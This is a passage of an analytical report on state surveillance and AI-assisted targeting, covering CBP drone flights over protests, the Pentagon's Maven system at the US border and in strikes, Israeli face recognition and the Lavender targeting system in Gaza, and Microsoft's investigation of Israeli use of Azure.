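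CBP regularly lends the drones to other agencies. In 2011, police in North Dakota borrowed one during an armed standoff with a rancher who had refused to return six stray cows, and used it to tell when they could safely arrest him. According to POGO, a government watchdog group, CBP confirmed to The Intercept that it also flew a Predator over the protests against the Dakota Access oil pipeline in 2016 and 2017. 404 Media's *CBP Flew Drones to Help ICE 50 Times in Last Year* is based on flight logs from March 2024 to March 2025.

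CBP approves such loans itself, without a judge. When an outside agency makes a request, CBP staff consider whether that agency has the authority to receive the information and whether CBP has the authority to help. *CBP Has Not Ensured Safeguards for Data Collected Using Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2018), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, found that CBP had skipped the first step of a privacy review for the computers that handle the drones' data because its officials didn't know it was required. The audit also found weak access controls. CBP accepted all ten of the inspector general's recommendations.

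The auditors noted that aviation rules kept the drones above 19,000 feet, a physical safeguard that might prevent their cameras from capturing identifying features. But police or agents could link the footage to someone they met on the ground, and CBP's policy allowed it to store recordings for up to five years.

### Minneapolis and Los Angeles

On May 29, 2020, four days after a police officer killed George Floyd, a CBP Predator drone flew from North Dakota to Minneapolis and circled for about 90 minutes at roughly 20,000 feet. CBP said it was preparing to provide live video to law enforcement officers. The recording, which CBP released after a public records request, mostly shows clouds, according to Privacy International's *US CBP releases aerial surveillance video of Minneapolis protests*.

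According to a New York Times report summarized by Crumpe (2020), an ICE agent had requested the Minneapolis drone. The flight was part of a larger effort in which DHS used drones, helicopters and planes to record about 270 hours of footage of protests in 15 cities.

Minneapolis appears to lie outside the border zone, which reaches about 115 miles, because Duluth, the nearest point on the Great Lakes, is more than 130 miles away. McKay and Mehrotra (2020) wrote in *U.S. Customs and Border Protection Flew a Predator Surveillance Drone Over Minneapolis* that the city is technically within the zone. Either way, the zone mainly concerns stops and searches on the ground, and CBP justified the flight as help for another agency.

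House Democrats asked CBP for documents. A separate investigation by the Air Force inspector general, which did not cover CBP, examined National Guard planes that had watched protests in four cities. It found that their crews had gathered information on crowds and fires without breaking the rules on military intelligence about Americans (Baldor, 2020, *Pentagon says use of surveillance planes in protests was legal*).

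In June 2025, at least two Predators flew over protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles. Because they flew without call signs, aviation enthusiasts had to identify them from air traffic control recordings. CBP then confirmed that the flights supported ICE, according to 404 Media's *CBP Confirms It Is Flying Predator Drones Above Los Angeles*. Palabra's *Predator drones shift from border patrol to protest surveillance* reported that trackers found the flights continued for at least four more days. US officials told palabra that the government had a policy against flying Predators over demonstrations, although CBP had already flown them over demonstrations in North Dakota and Minneapolis.

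CBP described the flights as "officer safety surveillance," denied monitoring protected speech and said the drones had no face recognition, according to FLYING's *CBP Deploys Predator Drones, Black Hawks to Surveil Downtown LA*. An aerial view of burning vehicles and moving crowds can help officers avoid danger, which justifies watching the scene live but not storing footage of everyone there for years. The lack of face recognition on the drones is also limited reassurance, because agents on the ground can scan faces with their phones.

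On June 10, DHS posted drone footage of what it called "LA rioters" on X, though it is unclear whether a Predator filmed it. Five senators objected in a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2025). They cited a 2013 DHS privacy assessment that limits access to video from CBP aircraft to authorized staff who need it. If the footage came from a CBP aircraft, posting it seems to violate that rule. The senators also asked who had requested the flights and whether DHS had identified any protesters.

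Representative Jimmy Gómez introduced a bill to keep Predators and other government drones away from demonstrations. It went to the House Judiciary Committee. Like the face recognition bills, it will expire at the end of this Congress if it doesn't pass.

### When software does the watching

Human labor limited what Baltimore's police could do with their recordings. If 20 analysts each worked eight hours a day, and tracing an hour of one person's movements took an hour, they could trace 160 hours a day, or 13 people for the 12 hours of daylight, in a city of nearly 600,000. Software that linked dots reliably could trace everyone. It could also find people who regularly met or visited the same address, which no team of analysts could do across a whole city.

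Predators already have some of this ability. Palabra reported in 2025 that a Predator can track scores of people within 15 nautical miles, a circle of about 940 square miles. That is far fewer people than live in such an area, and the radar detects movement but does not identify who is moving. When the senators wrote to DHS, it had not disclosed what information the drones collected in Los Angeles, so it is unclear whether software followed individual protesters.

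Border Patrol now wants drones that do more without an operator. According to *AI drone "first responders" could soon track migrants at US border* (Rahman, 2026), the agency's procurement records from November 6, 2026, describe drones that would launch from a dock within five minutes of an alert from a tower or sensor. Their software would find and follow several people or vehicles at once, by day or night, and alert agents. CBP was still researching the market and had not decided to buy any.

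On open land, such drones could check whether a tower had mistaken a cow for a person before agents drove out, or find lost migrants before they died of exposure. The drones would also remove a practical limit on surveillance, since CBP would no longer need an operator to decide which person to follow. Adam Isacson, who studies border security at the Washington Office on Latin America, told palabra that the government would have drones to spare for cities because there was so little left to monitor at the border. The Border Patrol made 98,708 apprehensions at the southwest border in fiscal 2026.

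Small drones also fly much lower than Predators, so altitude no longer helps hide people's faces. ICE bought Skydio drones under a $514,000 contract in 2025 and has confirmed using small drones to monitor protests, according to DroneXL (2026). People who see a drone overhead often can't find out who is flying it. According to the ACLU, after people in Minnesota reported drones over their communities, city and state police said the drones weren't theirs, and DHS declined to comment. Federal aviation authorities have banned other drones from flying near DHS vehicles, which makes it harder for journalists to film agents from the air.

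The Baltimore ruling gives people in these places little protection. It doesn't bind courts in Minnesota or California, and it concerned a 45-day record of a whole city. A drone that follows someone for an hour is closer to the short-term surveillance that courts have allowed. If CBP stored the tracks from many such flights and made them searchable, they would begin to resemble Baltimore's record. CBP's retention period is five years, about 40 times as long as Baltimore's 45 days.

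## Military tracking systems used against smugglers and at the border

CBP's Predator drones are a version of a military aircraft. Since 2025 the armed forces have brought their own sensors, analysts and targeting software to the US-Mexico border, and law enforcement records now also go into a military system. Since September 2025 the US military has been killing people it suspects of smuggling drugs by sea, an offense that normally leads to arrest.

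### From drone video to a list of targets

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that some footage from Iraq and Afghanistan went entirely unreviewed. Maven's first product was software that recognized objects in video from small ScanEagle drones. The team took it to the Middle East after six months of development, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir replaced it.

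Project Maven is now a group of AI programs. The best known is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds on Gotham, a platform it also sells to police. Computer-vision models search live drone or satellite video and draw a yellow box around each possible target. The system combines these detections with radar, intercepted communications and other sources on a single map. In 2024, the version used by Central Command, the US military headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

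A user then checks the software's label and selects a target. The system lists nearby aircraft and weapons and compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can order the attack and watch the result in the same program. A large language model summarizes documents and answers questions in ordinary English. That model was Claude, made by Anthropic, which has since fallen out with the Pentagon over limits on the model's use.

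### Speed and accuracy

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a 2003 Iraq war cell of more than 2,000. The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on February 28, 2026. CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as had been possible before.

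The published accuracy figures are older and less impressive. Lawfare's review of a history of the project by the journalist Katrina Manson reports that early detections were wrong more than half the time, though one algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024.

| Accuracy | What it covers | Source |
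|---|---|---|
| About 80% | People, vehicles and types of building in drone video, a week into the first combat trials | Trajectory Magazine |
| Under 50% | Early detections for special operations troops | Lawfare |
| About 60% | Objects that Maven identified, overall | Air Force Times |
| Below 30% | The same, in bad weather or poor visibility | Air Force Times |
| 84% | Objects that human analysts identified | Air Force Times |

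These percentages may not all measure the same thing, and none of them separates missed objects from false alarms. People are supposed to check the labels, so the figures don't mean that 40% of strikes hit the wrong target. According to CSIS, the software has improved a good deal since, so the figures probably understate what it can do now.

How well people check targets depends on how much time they have. If the 20 people in the Army exercise had worked for 24 hours straight on 1,000 targets, each target would have gotten about 29 minutes of one person's time. The Iran campaign surely involved many more people, and they had prepared a lot of the targets in advance. But software that produces targets faster leaves less time to check each one unless the number of reviewers also grows.

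### Military sensors and Maven on the southern border

In January 2025 President Trump declared a national emergency at the southern border and told the Pentagon to help DHS gain full control of it. Northern Command, the military headquarters for the defense of North America, took on the work. Its *DoD Support to U.S. Border Security* describes more than 10,000 troops joining the roughly 2,500 already there. The command has since grouped all this work under the name Operation Ardent Vanguard, according to DVIDS, the military's media service.

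The troops brought surveillance equipment already used in operations abroad. It includes G-BOSS(E), a self-contained ground sensor system, according to the U.S. Army's *CPE-IEW&S Systems Bolster Southern Border Security*. Stryker armored vehicles carry a long-range scout sensor that gives Border Patrol agents the location of people to intercept, a lieutenant said in the U.S. Army's *DOD systems bolster border security operations*. The Pentagon also sent about 40 Air Force intelligence analysts, and military aircraft flew surveillance missions along the border and off the Mexican coast, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in March 2025 in *Pentagon Deploys Air Force Intel Analysts for Border Mission*.

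Officials have also confirmed that Northern Command uses Maven. General Gregory Guillot, who leads the command, said in August 2025 that it was moving to the system to share targeting information and other live data, and expected to finish that fall, according to Aviation Week's *NORTHCOM Transitioning To Maven Data-Sharing Platform*. In October, David Markowitz, then the Army's chief data officer, linked Maven to the border mission in Breaking Defense's *Border mission drives joint data sharing* (2025), saying that Northern Command's Maven combines "things the Army could never legally have access to," such as law enforcement data and information from DHS.

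Northern Command can hold those records because it is a joint headquarters with its own legal authorities. The Army sends Maven data from Vantage, another Palantir system, on its units' readiness. So the restriction on the Army still exists, but soldiers assigned to the joint command may be able to see records the Army itself can't keep. Markowitz stressed that the network verifies each user's identity and shows only the data that person is allowed to see. This is a safeguard if someone sets the permissions narrowly and checks them. Markowitz did not list the DHS databases involved, so it is unclear whether they include license plate records or face matches.

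A later project uses Maven to plan troop deployments. *Advancing the frontline*, an Army article (Mills, 2026), describes data scientists who have worked since May 2026 with Joint Task Force-Southern Border, Northern Command's force on the border. Commanders had been relying on week-old reports of where people had crossed. The team is building a model inside Maven to forecast which areas will need mobile radar or quick reaction forces. The model is a regression, which estimates how the number of detections changes with other factors.

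This model uses totals for stations, sectors and states, so it poses much less risk to privacy than software that follows individuals. It was still unfinished in June 2026. The team aims for an accuracy of "three to five standard deviations," which is an odd target because standard deviations can express how unlikely a result would be by chance, but not how often a forecast is right. None of these statements describes a case where Maven led agents to a particular person.

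Information also goes from the military to police. *Statement of General Gregory M. Guillot*, presented to senators in March 2026, describes a new task force against drug cartels that brings together more than 20 agencies. The task force develops cartel targets for its partners and gives federal law enforcement leads from foreign intelligence operations. Intelligence work abroad follows different rules from criminal investigations at home, so a defendant may find such a lead as hard to challenge as drivers find the secret Border Patrol tips behind traffic stops.

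### What the Posse Comitatus Act allows

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, the main legal barrier between soldiers and police work, makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. In practice, it keeps troops from making arrests, searching people and seizing property for the police. It does not bind the Coast Guard, which is also a law enforcement agency, or National Guard troops under a governor's command.

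Congress has allowed the military to give police a good deal of indirect help. The military may share information it collects during its normal operations, lend equipment, and operate sensors for police. One provision lets troops monitor ground traffic at an agency's request for up to 25 miles inside the country if they first detected it outside the border. A soldier may therefore find a group of migrants with a thermal camera and radio their position to the Border Patrol, whose agents make the arrest. The act restricts who may stop a person but has little effect on who watches people or stores the records, so it is a weak safeguard against mass surveillance.

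Guillot testified that troops on the border do not take part directly in civilian law enforcement. But the Pentagon has turned stretches of the border into National Defense Areas, which it treats as parts of military bases, and soldiers there may detain trespassers until police or agents collect them. Any base commander needs some such power to keep intruders out, but here the base is a strip of land that migrants have to cross, so trespassing on it is nearly the same act as crossing the border. By July 2026 there were five of these areas, and the Pentagon had announced a sixth.

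GAO's *Southern Border Security* (2026) puts the mission's total cost from October 2024 through March 2026 at $2.64 billion. About $1.45 billion of this was for "border security," a category that combines detection and monitoring with aviation, training, supplies and intelligence analysis. The defense areas cost $387 million. Another $73 million went to "territorial integrity," which includes wider sensor networks in the air, at sea and under water. The accounts don't show how much was spent on AI or on surveillance overall.

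Most of the money came from other parts of the defense budget. The Pentagon redirected $1.74 billion in fiscal 2025, 73% of it from the upkeep of military buildings. Only $305 million of the total is eligible for repayment by DHS. If DHS had to pay for everything it asked for, it would have more reason to consider whether it needed military help.

### Arrests at sea and strikes on boats

The traditional way to stop a drug boat begins with a search much like the one in the Georgia Tech group's Pacific simulation. A patrol plane or radar finds a suspicious vessel, and a ship or helicopter goes to meet it. Navy ships carry Coast Guard teams because the Coast Guard can make arrests. If the boat doesn't stop, a marksman in a helicopter may fire warning shots and then shoot out the engines. The team boards the boat, tests the cargo and detains the crew, whom prosecutors can bring before a US court.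 Guillot's statement confirms that the Navy and Coast Guard still do this work.

In September 2025 the US military began destroying suspected smuggling boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. By February 20, 2026, 43 attacks had killed at least 148 people (OPB, 2026, *US military strikes another alleged drug boat in eastern Pacific, killing 3*). By December 1, the strikes had killed at least 249 people and destroyed at least 81 vessels (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles, 2026, *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249*). A strike the day before had killed six people, and concerns about its legality remained (Ceder, 2026, *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist*).

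The Trump administration's legal argument is that the United States is in an armed conflict with Latin American drug cartels, which it blames for the drugs reaching American communities. It calls the people on the boats "narcoterrorists." In a war, soldiers may kill enemy fighters without trying to arrest them first. If there is such a conflict, the Posse Comitatus Act would not apply either, since the troops would be fighting an enemy, not enforcing drug laws.

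Critics argue that smuggling cocaine is a crime and that a crew carrying it for money is not an army attacking the United States, so its members are civilians whom the military may not target. *The U.S. Has Killed 227 Civilians in Boat Strikes* (Turse, 2026) reported on the first year of strikes under a headline that called them murders.

The harm that drugs do, however serious, is not enough to justify the administration's view. Under the laws of war, an armed conflict with a group depends on organized armed violence, so the administration would have to show that the cartels are fighting the United States and that the people on each boat are part of that fight. Congress has not stopped the strikes. The Senate rejected a resolution to end them by 51 votes to 48 in October 2025, and the House rejected a similar one by 216 to 210 that December.

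There is little public evidence about individual boats. Southern Command, the headquarters for Latin America, typically announces that a vessel was traveling along known trafficking routes and was engaged in trafficking, and posts a video of the explosion. NPR's *U.S. strike on alleged drug boat kills 3 in Pacific Ocean* (2026) reports that the command provided no evidence for its allegation about a boat it struck in late May 2026. CBS News' *Strike on alleged drug boat kills 6 in Eastern Pacific* reports the same of a strike in March and notes that most of the military's statements follow this pattern.

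Little is publicly documented about AI in these strikes. Southern Command's announcements mention routes and trafficking, but not the software or analysis used to pick out the boat. Aviation Week's list of commands gaining access to Maven under a 2025 contract includes Northern Command but not Southern Command, although CSIS describes the combatant commands in general as users. The closest case in the region is the capture of Venezuela's president Nicolás Maduro in early 2026, when US forces reportedly used Claude through a Palantir system. Nobody has shown that the military used AI to choose any of the 81, though it could plausibly use AI to find small boats across a large area of sea.

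### The school in Minab

On February 28, the first day of the Iran war, US missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The building had once belonged to an Iranian naval base. It had had its own wall since 2015 and separate entrances by early 2016, according to a Washington Post analysis of satellite images published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A preliminary Pentagon inquiry found in March that the United States was probably responsible and that outdated targeting data may have been the cause.

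Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, argues that people were at fault, though many at first suspected AI, citing former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. The compound was probably a "deliberate" target, which analysts had put on a list long before the war. Reviewers would have looked at it again in the last day or two before the strike, but nobody seems to have noticed the school. Albergotti writes that the military used AI mostly for unknown or moving targets, and that AI comparing old and new images, or simply searching the internet, might have saved the children.

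The Los Angeles Times found a more specific failure, summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. An analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool was not connected to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. Commanders could also have requested an optional extra check of the intelligence, called target vetting, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

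Old pictures are only part of the explanation. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The wall and the new entrances were at least three years old by then, so the pictures should have shown them. Someone still had to ask why a naval building had its own wall and gate, or compare the pictures with earlier ones.

A Bloomberg investigation in September partly blamed AI for the strike on an Iranian school. It cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, according to Erfan's newsletter article *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026). The officials listed flawed intelligence, outdated images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes, so the newsletter's title overstates what they said. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to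 Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported.

These accounts are mostly compatible. People had already labeled the school a target years earlier, so the software may never have done so. A system that made 1,000 strikes a day possible could still have contributed if reviewers had less time for each one or assumed the software would have caught a mistake. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, warned in Albergotti's article of the risk of "short-circuiting critical human review." He also told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

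Only the Pentagon can settle how much each cause mattered. Its investigation, opened in March, included interviews with service members involved in the strike. In July lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). That month CNN reported that the military had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The Pentagon still hadn't released its findings on November 26, according to Newsweek.

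### Proof for an arrest and proof for a strike

A police officer needs probable cause to arrest someone, and a prosecutor must later prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. The defendant can see the evidence, question the witnesses and ask a judge to exclude what officers obtained unlawfully. These protections work poorly when officers hide the source of a tip, but they give someone outside the agency a chance to find a mistake.

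A commander who orders a strike must distinguish military targets from civilians, using the information available at the time. The commander does not have to prove that anyone committed a crime, and no judge reviews the decision beforehand. This makes sense in a conventional war, because an enemy soldier is a lawful target even if he has done nothing wrong. A smuggler in civilian clothes is much harder to recognize. A camera can find a fast boat with three engines, and a tracker can show that it left a known smuggling port, but neither can show what is in the hold or whether a passenger is a trafficker, a fisherman or someone who paid for a ride.

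The same mistake also has very different consequences in a search and in a strike. Suppose analysts are right about nine boats in ten, which would be excellent compared with the systems described earlier. If the Coast Guard stopped 81 boats on their advice, it would search about eight without finding drugs and let the crews go. If the military destroyed all 81, with about three people on each, it would kill roughly 25 people whose boats carried no drugs. The real error rate is unknown, partly because a strike usually sinks the cargo along with the crew.

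Survivors could help establish whether a strike hit smugglers, because the government would have to either charge them or let them go. After a strike in October 2025, the United States sent two survivors home to Colombia and Ecuador instead of prosecuting them, and Ecuador released its citizen for lack of evidence. In June 2026, a strike in the Caribbean killed two people and left six alive, and PBS reported that it was unclear whether anyone had rescued them.

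## Checkpoint cameras and phone interception in the Palestinian territories

The Posse Comitatus Act keeps American troops out of most police work, but Israel's army does that work in much of the West Bank, which Israel captured in 1967. It runs checkpoints, arrests Palestinian residents and gathers intelligence on them, so a photograph a soldier takes on the street can later affect whether the person in it gets through a checkpoint. In Gaza, the army has used an archive of intercepted phone calls to plan airstrikes, according to Israeli intelligence sources.

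### Blue Wolf and Red Wolf

The best-documented face recognition systems are in Hebron. About 33,000 Palestinians and 850 Israeli settlers live in H2, the part of the city under Israeli military control, but only the Palestinians have to use its checkpoints, according to Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023). Amnesty argues that the technology helps enforce a system of apartheid, an accusation Israel rejects.

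Both systems depend on records that Israel already held. Wolf Pack, an army database, is meant to include every Palestinian in the West Bank, with their photo, address, relatives, permits and license plates, and whether they are wanted by Israeli authorities. The army shares it with Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service. Soldiers used to phone an operator to look up people they had stopped, who often waited a very long time for the answer.

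Blue Wolf, a phone app, replaced that call. A soldier photographs a face, and the app runs a one-to-many search, as ICE's app does, and shows the person's record. A sergeant who served in Hebron said that the app could also display an instruction to arrest, detain or release the person. The app could shorten the waits, but soldiers also used it to add new faces to the database. Two soldiers who served in Hebron in 2020 said that the app ranked units by how many Palestinians they photographed, and that commanders gave prizes to the best battalion. The top score appeared to be more than 1,000 a week. At that pace, one unit could take about eight months to take as many photos as there are Palestinian residents in H2.

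The sergeant described calling people over for an identity check to photograph them. Soldiers also took pictures during "intelligence mapping," night raids in which they record a home's layout and occupants without suspecting anyone there. In September 2021 the Israeli rights group B'Tselem filmed soldiers making a family, including children, line up outside for photos, although the general in charge of the West Bank had ordered an end to such raids.

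At checkpoints, Red Wolf's cameras scan each Palestinian who wants to cross, without a soldier having to take the picture. The software then shows soldiers green to let the person go, yellow to stop them for questioning or red to arrest them, according to Infinity Compliance's *Facial recognition powers ‘automated apartheid’ in Israel*, which summarizes Amnesty's findings. The system also stores the faces of people who never registered.

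People who aren't in the database may be turned back at a checkpoint. Eyad, a Hebron resident, told Amnesty International that soldiers can say your name isn't there, "and then you're not allowed to pass through" to your own house. The risk of being kept from home gives residents a strong reason to accept enrollment, whereas in the United States a person missing from a database mainly risks a false match.

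The army also has a technical reason to want everyone enrolled, because the system misidentifies fewer people when its gallery is complete. But a checkpoint could do without a gallery by comparing each face with the photo on that person's identity card. Amnesty's campaign against face recognition does not cover such one-to-one checks.

The army says on its website that Hebron's network of cameras and sensors lets soldiers identify people and respond to incidents faster and at lower cost. It adapted parts of the network from systems it had used in Gaza. In East Jerusalem, the Israeli police run a separate face recognition network, Mabat 2000, which Amnesty says helps the authorities identify protesters.

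### How strong the Hebron evidence is

Amnesty interviewed 21 people in May and June 2022, seven of them in Hebron. It also used soldiers' testimony collected by Breaking the Silence, a group of Israeli veterans, and checked 39 videos from social media. Fifteen of the videos showed detentions in which Israeli forces appeared to use surveillance technology, but all of those detentions took place in East Jerusalem, so the videos provide little evidence about the Hebron checkpoints.

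The evidence for Blue Wolf is strong. Four soldiers described it, The Washington Post reported on it in 2021, and Israeli forces acknowledged the app in an instructional video, although they haven't officially confirmed that it uses face recognition. Seven interviews in Hebron can't show how often the systems give a wrong result or keep people from their homes. Amnesty's researchers also couldn't survey Hebron's cameras as thoroughly as Jerusalem's because of the risk to staff.

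Amnesty chose not to contact Israeli officials during its research. It wrote to the government on April 19, 2023, shortly before publication, and received no reply in time. The army later said that it carries out "necessary security and intelligence operations," according to The Times of Israel's *Israel increasingly using facial recognition to track Palestinians*. This statement neither confirms nor denies Amnesty's account of how Red Wolf works. Amnesty accepts that some Israeli policies may have legitimate security aims but considers the way Israel carries them out grossly disproportionate.

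### Unit 8200's archive of phone calls

Unit 8200, Israel's rough equivalent of the US National Security Agency, once stored the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it considered suspects. It then began storing the calls of millions on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. The magazine published the investigation in August 2025 with the news site Local Call and the Guardian, based on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources.

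The idea goes back to a wave of stabbings in 2015. Many of the attackers were teenagers unknown to the security services, so a list of suspects didn't help. Yossi Sariel, then an intelligence officer in the West Bank, responded by "tracking everyone, all the time," according to an officer who served under him. His project merged several intelligence databases, and Unit 8200 developed software that rated how dangerous each text message was. Sariel became head of the unit in 2021 and won the support of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for a separate area within Azure.

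Sources described the goal as storing "a million calls an hour." That is 24 million calls a day, or between four and five for each of the roughly 5.5 million Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza. The leaked documents suggest that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, which the Guardian equated to 200 million hours of audio. If calls averaged three minutes, that would be about five and a half months of calls at the target rate. The Guardian's conversion is rough because compressed phone audio takes up much less space than it assumes. The total also covers all Israeli military data on those servers, and the reporters couldn't tell how much belonged to Unit 8200.

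Unit 8200 justified the archive as a way to predict attacks, and several sources said it had saved Israeli lives. One officer gave the example of a caller who says he wants to become a martyr. But like Baltimore's aerial pictures, the archive also covers people who weren't suspects at the time, and sources described at least two other uses for it. An officer who had recently served in the West Bank said that when the army needs to arrest someone but doesn't have a good enough reason, the archive "is where they find the excuse." Three sources said the army had also used it to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza.

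Microsoft said it had not known that anyone was using its products to monitor civilians. The army said it complies with international law, and after publication it denied that Microsoft had worked with it "on the storage or processing of data." Microsoft later found that Israel's Ministry of Defense had been using Azure storage in the Netherlands, so the denial can be true only if read very narrowly.

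### Lavender and the tracking of people to their homes

Human Rights Watch (2024) describes four digital tools that the army used in Gaza.

| Tool | What it produces |
|---|---|
| The Gospel | Lists of buildings and other structures to attack |
| Lavender | Ratings of people by their suspected ties to armed groups |
| Where's Daddy? | An indication that a target is at a particular place, so that the army can attack there |
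| Evacuation monitor | An estimate, from mobile phones, of how far people have left parts of northern Gaza |

The evacuation monitor could protect civilians by warning commanders that people remain in an area. But if the phones in a neighborhood lost power, the area would look empty even if residents were still there.

Most of what is publicly known about Lavender comes from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call based on six unnamed Israeli intelligence sources (Karner, *Habsora*). The sources said that the army relied almost completely on Lavender in the first weeks of the war, and that it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants (+972 Magazine). An officer typically spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to check that the target was a man, according to Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza*. The army reportedly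 knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

At 20 seconds per name, one person could approve all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. By the earlier calculation, reviewers in the US campaign in Iran would have had about 29 minutes per target.

The 10% must be the share of people marked by Lavender who were marked wrongly. If it were the false alarm rate, the system would have wrongly flagged about 200,000 of Gaza's roughly 2.2 million residents, far more than the reported total. About 3,700 of the 37,000 people marked would therefore have been errors, or about one in every 600 residents who weren't militants. That false alarm rate would be excellent for a border camera, but here each error could lead to an attack on someone's home. The number of people marked would change if the army moved the rating cutoff for targets.

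The Where's Daddy? system tracked the marked people and alerted the army when they returned home, often to their families, according to The Conversation. An officer quoted by Longreads (2024) said that the army bombed suspected militants in their homes "without hesitation, as a first option." Another source described attacking houses when the target wasn't there and killing the family, according to a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). In this account, the army used home addresses, an ordinary administrative record, to choose where to bomb.

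The army disputed the report, telling the Guardian in April 2024 that it did not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently, under international law and the army's own rules.

In both accounts, a person approves each target, and the accounts differ mainly on how much that person checked. Twenty seconds hardly allows an independent examination. But the figure comes from anonymous sources talking about the first weeks of the war, and the army's practice may have changed. The army could settle the question by publishing how long its analysts spent on each name and how many they rejected. It is also unclear whether Unit 8200's call archive fed Lavender, since the sources linked the archive only to airstrikes in general.

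### What Microsoft found and cut off

In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that its first review, which included interviews with dozens of employees, had found "no evidence to date" that the Israeli army had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. The company acknowledged that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers or on other companies' clouds. According to the Institute for Human Rights and Business' *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, the reviewers got the least information from the people who knew the most.

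The August report led to a second review by the law firm Covington & Burling. On September 25, 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Microsoft disabled specific cloud storage and AI subscriptions used by one unit of the ministry to enforce its standard terms, which prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. Anthropic and OpenAI have also tried to set limits through contracts.

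Microsoft's investigators read financial records, internal documents and messages, but they never opened the Israeli defense ministry's files because the company promises its customers privacy. They could measure how much storage the ministry used but could not confirm that it contained phone calls. The privacy promise also makes Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance hard to enforce. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that the company could not access.

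The ministry kept most of its other services. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which closed the case in June 2026, confirms that the company still supplies it with software, cloud services, AI services such as translation, and cybersecurity help. Covington's factual findings had not changed since September. Microsoft promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts, periodic reviews of sensitive projects and an anonymous channel for employees' concerns. It is also reexamining how it manages security clearances in some countries, which could matter a good deal if staff with Israeli clearances feel unable to tell headquarters what a project is for.

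The Decoder noted that the summary doesn't mention departures from Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary, including its general manager's. In May 2026, EFF and other groups had asked Microsoft to publish the full findings.

Microsoft's cutoff probably did not erase any recordings. According to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against Microsoft over Israeli data*, Microsoft said the customer had moved its data to another provider in August, before the cutoff. JNS cited the Guardian's report that Unit 8200 had moved the archive to Amazon Web Services.

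### Regulators abroad and courts at home

In 2022 Israel's Justice Ministry warned that human rights laws in France and Germany could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel, and that the Netherlands was working on a similar law. Unit 8200 still went ahead with storing the archive abroad.

In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a rights group, filed a complaint with Ireland's data protection regulator, which supervises Microsoft because the company's European headquarters are there. The complaint cites employees who allege that Microsoft helped remove evidence of the surveillance from European data centers, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Helped Israel Hide Illegal Tracking, Activists Say* (2025). Microsoft replied that the customer chose to transfer the data and that the transfer had not impeded Microsoft's investigation. A year later, the regulator was still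 waiting for Microsoft to answer questions about part of the complaint.

Palestinians use an app called Al Munasseq to apply for permits to travel, work or get medical care. Applicants submit fingerprints and photographs, and permit holders must send a selfie with their location turned on to prove that they have returned. Amnesty's technologists found that Microsoft servers in the Netherlands handle some of the app's functions. On December 7, 2026, two advocacy groups asked the Dutch regulator to act on the app, according to Novara Media's *Microsoft Hosts Israeli App Used to Enforce Apartheid Against Palestinians* (2026).

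The Israeli unit that runs the Al Munasseq app calls it "entirely voluntary" and says that people can get every service another way. In its statement, the unit doesn't say whether the other ways take much longer, which would affect how voluntary the app is. Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app* reports that a technical review found the app's permissions could allow round-the-clock tracking, but that the groups citing the review said such tracking had not been proven.

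European regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide revenue, which gives them real leverage over Microsoft. Their leverage over the army is indirect and depends largely on where it stores its data. If the army keeps Wolf Pack on its own servers, the regulators may have no influence over it.

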